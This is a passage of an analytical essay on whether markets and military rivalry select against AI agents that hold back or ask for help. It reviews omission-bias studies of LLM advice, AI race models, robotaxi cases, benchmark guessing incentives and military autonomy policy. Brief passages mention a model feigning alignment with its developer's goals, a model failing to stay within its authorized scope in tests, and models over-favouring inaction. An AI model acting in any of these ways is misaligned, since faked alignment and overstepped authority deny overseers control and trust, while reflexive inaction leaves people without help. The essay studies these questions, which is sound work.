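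The constitution does give Claude a fallback for a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as the one against helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing. This avoids Sunstein's paradox because the prohibitions cover only Claude's own actions and don't require it to prevent harm by others. But Claude can comply fully with them and still do nothing while something terrible happens, so Anthropic has to rely on the rest of the constitution to make Claude useful in an emergency.

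OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under its 2025 editions, a model should weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking the user. When a model acts as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI wants it to lean towards caution and keep expected irreversible harm low. This is a better rule than "when in doubt, do nothing", since a death that the agent could have prevented is also irreversible. But it only works if the model properly accounts for the harm of inaction.

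### A preference for inaction

Experiments suggest that many models don't properly weigh the harm of holding back, at least when they give moral advice. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested for this bias by giving moral dilemmas to several chatbots and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The chatbots had a stronger omission bias than the people and usually favoured inaction. A second experiment with 474 people confirmed this. It also found that most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

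Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, point out that that earlier work used only 13 paired dilemmas, so they wrote 218 pairs and tested eight models on them. In one pair, a friend could put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model must decide whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, he is about to kill the deer, and the model must decide whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its advice depends on what the friend will do if the model doesn't intervene, rather than on what is best for the deer.

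The table shows how often each model chose inaction in both versions, chose action in both, or consistently preferred the same outcome.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
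| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. The eight models are mostly small or old, so these rates may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

The rates are also higher than they would be for typical dilemmas. To find hard cases, Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the dilemmas in which at least two of the philosophers consistently preferred opposite outcomes. The models chose inaction both times in about 30% of these dilemmas on average, compared with about 12% in a random sample of the rejected ones. "No" also meant inaction in both versions, so a model that simply tends to say "no", as most did in the work of Cheung and colleagues, would score as biased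 too.

Choosing inaction twice isn't necessarily a mistake. Some philosophers hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone with that view might decline to intervene in either version. But this is a poor defence of the model's advice in another example from Lee and colleagues, where it tells one patient to go ahead with an operation that is already booked and another not to book the same operation. The medical facts are identical, so at least one of the patients gets bad advice.

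Lee and colleagues found that asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias and made their answers more consistent. But a lower omission rate sometimes came with more dilemmas in which the model chose to act both times. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission rate in the table but chose to act both times in more than a fifth of the dilemmas. A developer who measured only omission bias could mistake a model that interferes too readily for one that weighs outcomes well.

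A model that favours inaction when giving advice isn't necessarily cautious when using tools. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested often carried on when they should have stopped. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes the biases they found. Developers may therefore have taught their models to recommend inaction without teaching them when to stop.

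## Do markets select against agents that hold back and ask?

Markets can push out cautious agents without anyone deciding to get rid of them. This can happen if buyers keep choosing the faster or cheaper product and developers copy whichever rival is growing. How far it goes depends on how much an agent gains by being bold and on who pays when a bold agent causes an accident.

A developer can be more or less cautious than its agent. Cautious developers test for longer, delay releases or stop training a model that worries them. But a developer could test a bold agent for two years before selling it, or rush out an agent that asks about everything. Most theory about AI races concerns developers, and it applies to agents only as far as an agent's caution slows its developer down or reduces sales.

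### Three arguments about losing ground

In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Kokotajlo considers prosaic alignment, the attempt to make AI safe with today's methods. His main premise is the conjecture that the most capable systems will come from cutting-edge algorithms, training objectives and data, and that a system lacking any of these will be much less competitive.

A developer who wants a safe system then has two options. She can train it from the start on whatever her safety method requires, such as imitating a mentor, but according to the conjecture it will be weaker than its rivals. Or she can train the strongest system possible and then retrain it to be safe. The system stays strong, but it may already have its own goals and only pretend to adopt hers. Kokotajlo concludes that a competitive safety method must deliberately create a misaligned system and then try to repair it.

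He later softened this, because the dilemma doesn't arise if the strongest systems have no goals, which might be true of a program that only predicts text. A commenter also suggested training the main skill and the safe behaviour together, and thought this would probably have little downside. The conjecture looks too strong for help-seeking in particular, since the model that Trinh and colleagues retrained to ask better questions also passed more tasks.

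A broader argument treats the market as a kind of natural selection. Selection can act on anything, with or without genes, whose variants differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates because of those traits. AI agents qualify because firms build many versions, copy the ones that sell and drop the rest. The argument also assumes that constraints put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught, so it will sometimes lose business to the less constrained agent. Buyers also tend to remove human checks after months without a visible error, to save money. The argument concludes that the most widespread agents will tend to have weak constraints, even if some developers build safe ones.

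This argument is persuasive about constraints that only cost money. But selection favours the agents that buyers, courts and insurers reward, and those aren't always the ones with the fewest constraints. An agent that can ask also has an option that an agent that always guesses lacks, and this puts it at a disadvantage only if it asks when guessing would have been better.

History offers examples on both sides. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Almost nobody would have chosen this outcome, but farming spread because it fed more people from the same land, and the larger population won the fights over territory. On the other side, many countries keep restricting nuclear power more than fossil fuels, even though Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. He suspects that the freedom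 to do this may be temporary. It exists now because people are far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes before selection can settle on the best practice for any one level of it.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) makes the more hopeful assumption that people with well-behaved AI can copy whatever an uncontrolled AI does to gain influence. The idea comes from board games where an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy himself. Similarly, if well-behaved AI is about as capable as uncontrolled AI, and nothing in a successful strategy requires bad goals, people should roughly keep the share of the world's resources that they start with.

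Caution could make this assumption false in several ways. A help-seeking agent whose mentor answers after an hour can't copy a strategy that requires acting within seconds. A very pessimistic agent won't copy a simple new move until its mentor has made it. A mentor may refuse a good plan because he can't understand it. And an agent willing to risk a ruinous conflict can make threats that a cautious one can't credibly return.

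In the discussion of the post, a critic argued that an AI which respects its user's mistakes will lose to one that doesn't. Christiano replied that the AI he has in mind would go beyond narrow instructions, gathering money and influence and keeping the user in control of them, because the user would want that on reflection. This is a good answer for an agent that can act on its own estimate of what the user wants, but a weaker one for an agent that has to stop and ask.

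If cautious agents start with a large share of capital, bold agents take longer to catch up. Suppose cautious agents manage 90% of an economy's capital and earn 3% a year, while bold agents manage the other 10% and earn 5%. The bold agents would catch up in about 114 years, or about 24 if they earned 13%. The arguments for selection show the direction of the pressure, but its strength matters at least as much.

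### A race with one prize

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculate how much safety developers give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has an ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

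A successful project is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

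s = μ / (e·n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The table also includes cases where teams know their own ability or everyone's, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
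|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These races are more dangerous when there are more rivals and safer when the rivals are friendlier. They are also safer when μ is high, because skill then decides the outcome and teams gain little by cutting corners. Races become more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

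In this model, when every team has full information, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 has a safety level of 0.3. At an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.6. A larger lead therefore lets the leader be more cautious, while equally strong teams take no precautions.

These are harsh assumptions for most AI products. There is one prize, each team chooses its safety level once, and nobody can respond to a rival's choice. A firm whose coding assistant comes out three months late will lose some customers, but it can win them back.

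### Repeated sales are kinder to caution

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in which developers earn income each round and compete for a final prize. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread.

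When the final prize is close and large, income earned along the way hardly matters. The table shows each developer's average reward per round when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Rewards are scaled so that a safe developer earns 1 against another safe developer. A safe developer earns almost nothing against an unsafe one.

| Chance of disaster from unsafe work | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe |
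|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

When the chance of disaster is 20%, both developers earn more if both are unsafe. At 60%, both would earn more if both were safe, but each earns more by being unsafe whatever the other does. At 70%, neither gains by becoming unsafe if the other stays safe. But a developer who thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe can expect 0.5 from being safe and 0.675 from being unsafe, so unsafe work still tends to spread. Safe work spreads only when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% here. With five developers, the threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

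Caution does much better when the prize is remote and developers depend on their regular income. Suppose they share an income of 4 per round and precautions cost a safe developer 1. If nobody checks on them, developers who are always safe spread when the chance of disaster is above about 64%. Those who start safe and then copy their rival's last move spread when it is above 25%. If customers or regulators catch an unsafe developer half the time, and it then loses that round's income, always being safe wins even with no risk of disaster. In the race for a large prize, the same checks change almost nothing, because the lost income is tiny compared with the prize.

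So far, only the unsafe developer has lost its earnings in a disaster. If the safe rival loses everything too, the developer who starts safe and copies its rival needs a disaster risk of 50% to spread in the slow market without checks, up from 25%, because sharing the damage reduces the advantage of having been careful. It makes little difference in the fast race, where the safe developer has almost nothing left to lose.

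Han and colleagues conclude that too much caution can be a problem in slow markets, because risk-taking would sometimes raise developers' average payoffs. Their calculation leaves out the patient in the delayed ambulance, so it can't show that society would be better off with less caution.

Conditional strategies play a larger part in later work. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a race model with developers who copy their opponent's previous move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reconstructs the model and reports that the most common strategy is to be unsafe throughout when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, to start unsafe and then copy the opponent when it is 60%, and to start safe and then copy when it is 90%. If rival firms behave this way, both restraint and corner-cutting can spread from one firm to the others.

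### What liability and agreements change

A larger potential catastrophe doesn't necessarily make developers more careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that if a disaster hurts everyone equally, the harm doesn't affect any developer's decision.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a powerful system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each of two firms 1,000. If it works, the firm that deployed it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. A firm that expects its rival to deploy anyway loses 100 on average if it waits, but only 91 if it deploys first, because the 90% chance of gaining 10 is worth 9. It therefore deploys, although both firms would be much better off if neither did. The difference would still be 9 if the disaster were ten times as costly, because the firm faces the same expected loss from the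 disaster whichever of them deploys.

A cost that falls only on the firm that deploys does change the decision. In this example, an extra liability of more than 90 in the event of disaster would make waiting better. Tan's full model requires a liability of twice the shared cost. He also proposes that the winner share its prize, which weakens the reason to be first. Tan acknowledges that nobody could collect damages after a disaster that destroyed the courts, but he expects the threat of liability to deter unsafe deployment, which would prevent some of the largest disasters as well as smaller ones.

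In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and by 4% when both keep pace with safety research, which moves at 40% of racing speed. From a level start, pacing is worth more to both firms if racing carries a constant disaster risk above 6% a year, which is the growth they give up by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is when the risk is high. In between, either can be stable, so the outcome depends partly on what each firm expects the other to do.

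Fudenberg and Koh's result differs from Tan's largely because of what a rival does when a firm waits. In Tan's race, the rival goes ahead and takes nearly everything, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it may stop too, because it also wants to avoid the disaster. Tan's assumptions fit a contest for permanent dominance better than they fit the sale of office software.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other. When firms can respond, openness lets each one hold back on the condition that its rival does too.

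Firms can also influence one another directly. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) considers safe developers who give up some of their own speed to slow down unsafe ones, for instance by reporting them or refusing to work with them. If a sanction is strong enough to stop the unsafe developer and the prize is large, safe work can spread wherever the developers are better off with it. At the speed in the table, safe work can then spread at any disaster risk above 33%, instead of only above 78%. Sanctions can also hold back useful work when the risk is low. Rewards for safe developers, such as shared knowledge or staff, avoid that problem in several of the cases the researchers tried.

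These results concern how developers behave during a race. Once an agent is on sale, the law determines whether the company that built the model or the business that uses it pays for accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines what happens when the model's provider becomes liable too. The added liability gives firms a direct reason to invest in safety but also indirectly reduces investment, and either effect can be larger. In one case, the provider charges higher fees and nobody's investment or profit changes. Making the provider liable may therefore raise the price of a bold agent without making the agent ask for help more often.

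### When boldness loses money

Buyers have their own reasons to prefer a cautious agent. For example, a bank would lose far more from a mistaken $5 million transfer than it would gain from the ten minutes an agent saved by not asking first.

Developers can also limit caution to decisions where it matters. Suppose a delivery firm makes 1,000 trips, and the short way crosses the frozen lake on 20 of them. A call to the fisherman costs $20, and he always spots bad ice. A robot that calls before every trip adds $20 to the price of a delivery, but one that calls only at the lake adds 40 cents. A bold robot never calls and has a 1% chance of sinking on each crossing. If a robot is worth $20,000, its firm loses an average of $4 per delivery, ten times the cost of calling only at the lake.

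But the bold firm has an 82% chance of completing all 1,000 trips without losing a robot. If ten firms tried this, about eight would have no accident, and they would appear to spend 40 cents less per delivery than the cautious firm. A newcomer looking for a firm to copy would probably choose one of those eight. After 10,000 trips each, only about 13% of bold firms would still have a clean record, and the mistake would be obvious. Competition can therefore correct excessive boldness when accidents are frequent, but it does so poorly when they are rare and enormous, because careless firms may dominate the market before the first accident happens.

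An insurer could help because it would see the losses of all ten firms together, about two robots in 10,000 trips, and could charge each firm $4 a delivery from the start. Even firms that had been lucky would then pay a price that reflects the risk.

None of this works if someone else bears the loss. If a sinking robot also endangers skaters and its owner doesn't have to pay for that, neither the owner's accounts nor the insurance premium will include the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, in which firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread widely, appears late or is hard to trace to its source.

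Selective caution also requires an agent that can tell which decisions are dangerous, and the models Liu and colleagues tested didn't stop more reliably before riskier decisions. A firm can partly compensate for this by using ordinary software to require approval for large payments or deletions, but the software will cover only the dangers somebody anticipated.

### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis are one of the few markets where machines that ask people for help have competed for several years. In 2023, Waymo's closest American rival was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. That October in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, citing safety and saying the company had misrepresented information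 about its technology. Cruise halted its driverless service across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding it, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Waymo had about 3,000 cars by March 2026.

This case supports the claim that an accident can ruin a company, but it is much weaker evidence that the market favors cautious agents. The dragging happened when the car pulled over, a standard precaution, in a situation where it should have stayed still, so the problem wasn't too little caution. California's complaint about misleading information concerned the developer's conduct, and a company could be just as evasive about a very cautious car.

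Both companies used remote workers, so the comparison also doesn't set a firm that asks for help against one that doesn't. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in November 2023 that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time. Waymo's 70 remote operators amount to about one for every 43 cars. These figures measure different things, so we can't tell from them which company's cars asked for help more often. They do show that a robotaxi service can grow to thousands of cars while relying on human help, at least if each car needs little of it.

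A fair test would need many companies with similar technology and money, some of which never asked for help. With only two companies, the difference might be due to better software, a more patient parent company or luck. A regulator also withdrew Cruise's permits before passengers had much chance to choose between the services. Most language-model agents don't need a permit, so a serious accident might have less effect on their developers.

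### What AI developers have rewarded

Language models face a form of selection before they reach customers, because developers compare them on tests. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most of these tests reward guessing. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so a developer who wants to lead the rankings has a reason to train it to guess.

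OpenAI compared two of its own models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model scores higher if only correct answers count. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer gives it −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 75% sure. This corrects the incentive on a test, but it doesn't show whether users prefer a model that often answers "I don't know". Some newer tests, such as the paired tasks of Liu and colleagues, already penalize guessing.

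Developers can also reduce interruptions without making an agent bolder. Anthropic's automatic checker eliminated many of Claude Code's questions, yet caught far more dangerous commands than people did. If this is typical, competition may favour replacing slow, tired human mentors with fast automatic ones, and the quality of those replacements will then matter a great deal.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader's safety level depends on its lead. The International AI Safety Report describes the same pressure on developers in general, who may lose customers if they delay a release for more testing and a competitor doesn't. But this change concerned when Anthropic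 would stop building models, and it didn't make Claude any less inclined to ask.

By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down together so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The executives' statements are what one would expect from firms that would accept a slower race but don't want to slow down alone. But such statements are easy to make, and they don't show that any of these firms would hold back while a rival pressed on.

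Several of the companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a race model to the accord. It separates three reasons a firm might race: it values the near future more than the distant one, it doesn't bear all the danger it creates, and it wants to beat its rivals. Auditing alone doesn't remove any of these reasons. But Fudenberg and Koh's argument implies that pacing should be easier to sustain if the companies can see from the audits how far their rivals have got.

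OpenAI did hold back a product that September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The decision counts against the idea that competition always forces developers to release whatever they have, although OpenAI still had older models to sell and may have feared lawsuits or regulators as much as accidents. It also suggests that developers may sometimes require an agent to stay within its authority before they release it. An agent could meet that requirement and still guess at every ambiguous instruction, so even a strict release test would not necessarily favour agents that ask.

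## Does military rivalry select against them?

Armed forces have strong reasons to replace weapons that must wait for a mentor's answer, but weaker reasons to replace weapons that obey. A commercial rival can only be better, faster or cheaper, whereas an enemy can also attack faster than the mentor can reply to the agent, cut the link between them, and create situations the agent has never encountered.

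### One minute to decide

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base and killed both crew members. Patriot batteries fire missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot system misclassified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

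They also could not easily ask anyone, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

Suppose a crew has 60 seconds to decide what to do about an unidentified object, and an officer at headquarters needs 30 seconds to hear a question, check other radars and reply. If three objects arrive together, one officer can answer about two in time, but the third answer comes 30 seconds too late. Ten at once would take five officers. If the crew has only 20 seconds, extra officers don't help, because even the first answer comes too late. The crew or the machine must then decide alone, under existing orders.

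The attacker has a lot of control over these numbers. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or about 170 a day, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. These drones fly slowly, though, and leave defenders more time than missiles do.

But waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Soon afterwards, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. About ten days after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

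The coalition lost aircraft and trained crews to these mistakes, and some of its pilots lost trust in their own air defences. A US Defense Science Board task force later counted nine Patriot engagements with enemy ballistic missiles, compared with about 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate was likely to result in a death.

Suppose losing the battery would be twice as bad as shooting down a friendly jet. Then firing is better only if the object has more than a one-in-three chance of being a missile. Time pressure makes it harder to ask for help, but it doesn't by itself justify firing.

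### When jamming cuts the link

Drones that need constant human guidance are easy to disrupt and take several people to operate. In Ukraine, drones fly about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and CSIS reports that most of them depend on a continuous link to an operator. If jamming, distance or a hill breaks the link, most crash or drift off course. A single attack by a small drone typically occupies three to six people.

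Engineers have responded by making drones do more without an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, rank targets and detonate by themselves. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could likewise pursue a chosen target after losing contact. In both cases, a person still makes the most important decision, but before the link fails.

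Russia's V2U drone may go further. According to Just Security, it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. CSIS writes that Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, but also that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy from start to finish. Much of the information about the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence, so it is unclear how often the drone chooses its own targets.

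Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Both sides fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect. A human still operates these drones, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

### An enemy who creates the surprises

Plaut and colleagues' help-seeking agent may be unable to learn even a rule with a single cutoff if an enemy can choose situations precisely to make the agent fail.

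Suppose a commander wants a drone to attack only vehicles longer than 6 metres, but the drone knows only that the cutoff is between 5 and 9. It guesses 7. An enemy who knows both the true cutoff and the drone's guess drives past in a vehicle of 6.5 metres, and the drone wrongly lets it go. If the drone learns of its mistake and guesses the middle of the remaining range, its next cutoff is 5.75 metres. The enemy can then send out a vehicle of 5.9 metres, which the drone wrongly attacks. If lengths could take any value, the enemy could keep causing mistakes forever. If the drone measures to the nearest centimetre, it makes fewer than ten such mistakes, but a real battlefield has many more features than length.

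Just Security gives a more practical example. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it is unclear whether that approval extends to a single tank hiding in the area.

A cautious swarm might go home when it loses its link, in which case scattering the swarm becomes an easy defence. A bold swarm might attack anything that looks like a tank, and then the enemy can use decoys to make it waste its weapons. Because an enemy can exploit both hesitation and boldness, military rivalry favours agents that judge unfamiliar situations well, but not necessarily agents that never stop.

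### What the American government asks for

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, is trying hard to adopt AI faster. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda the department issued on 9 January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the strategy memorandum, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The Department of War (2026) also ordered the leaders of its main AI projects to demonstrate progress every month.

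Hegseth's statement is about how fast the department should adopt AI, so it doesn't directly address whether a weapon should ask before firing. But officials who rush to field a system have less time to find out when it should ask. Hegseth is right that delay can be harmful too, but we can't estimate either risk from his statement.

A September memorandum on defences against drones also pressures officials who hesitate. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Saying no therefore takes extra work. The memorandum leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged.

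Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command that month. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building affordable unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange". If each small drone needs several people, using fewer operators is an obvious way to save money.

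The department's safeguards may not keep up. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a congressional watchdog's survey of officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. Still, without monitoring, nobody can catch a system that fails to ask for help when it should.

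The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must either abstain by stopping or seek help by getting further input from an operator.

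To allow for speed, the directive also lets systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks skip the usual senior review if a person supervises them. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the latest revision added clarifications but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, but the department appears not to have published an update by early December.

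Some senators want firmer limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### Who sets the limits?

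The January orders also required suppliers to let the department use their models for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over AI blacklisting*, contract talks collapsed in late February 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk on 27 February, and Anthropic then sued.

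Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the designation in August. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports her finding that officials had wanted to retaliate against Anthropic for criticising the government. She found no comparable evidence that the company could sabotage its model. But the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes a senior official who insisted afterwards that the designation still stood. He may have meant a second designation, made under a different law, which Anthropic is challenging in another court.

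The two sides may disagree less about battlefield practice than about who decides what is allowed. According to Just Security's interpretation of the directive, the American military doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, although the department hasn't said so directly. Anthropic wanted that limit in its contract, where the department couldn't remove it without Anthropic's agreement.

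Trump's June memorandum strengthens the department's position. It requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. This puts a model at a disadvantage if its maker has trained it to refuse lawful orders, but not if it refers doubtful decisions to its own commander.

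### Language models in a simulated crisis

Armed forces can also use language models as advisers, which often have more time to ask for help than weapons do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what eight models recommend when they must choose from a fixed list. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that needed advice and adding sentences about the threat. They gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

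In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nuclear threats alone made up 22% of GLM's answers. Google's Gemini had the highest share of answers recommending no escalation, at 58%, but also the highest share recommending the use of nuclear weapons, at 1.9%.

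The models therefore showed restraint in most cases, but not reliably. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often. A higher rate isn't necessarily worse, because a threat can sometimes prevent an attack and the researchers had no correct answers to compare with.

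None of the listed options let a model ask the commander a question or request better intelligence. Models could decline to answer but rarely did. GLM had the most refusals and failures, with five refusals and just over 200 failures in about 47,600 answers. The experiment therefore measures which option models prefer when they have to choose, but not whether they would ask if they could.

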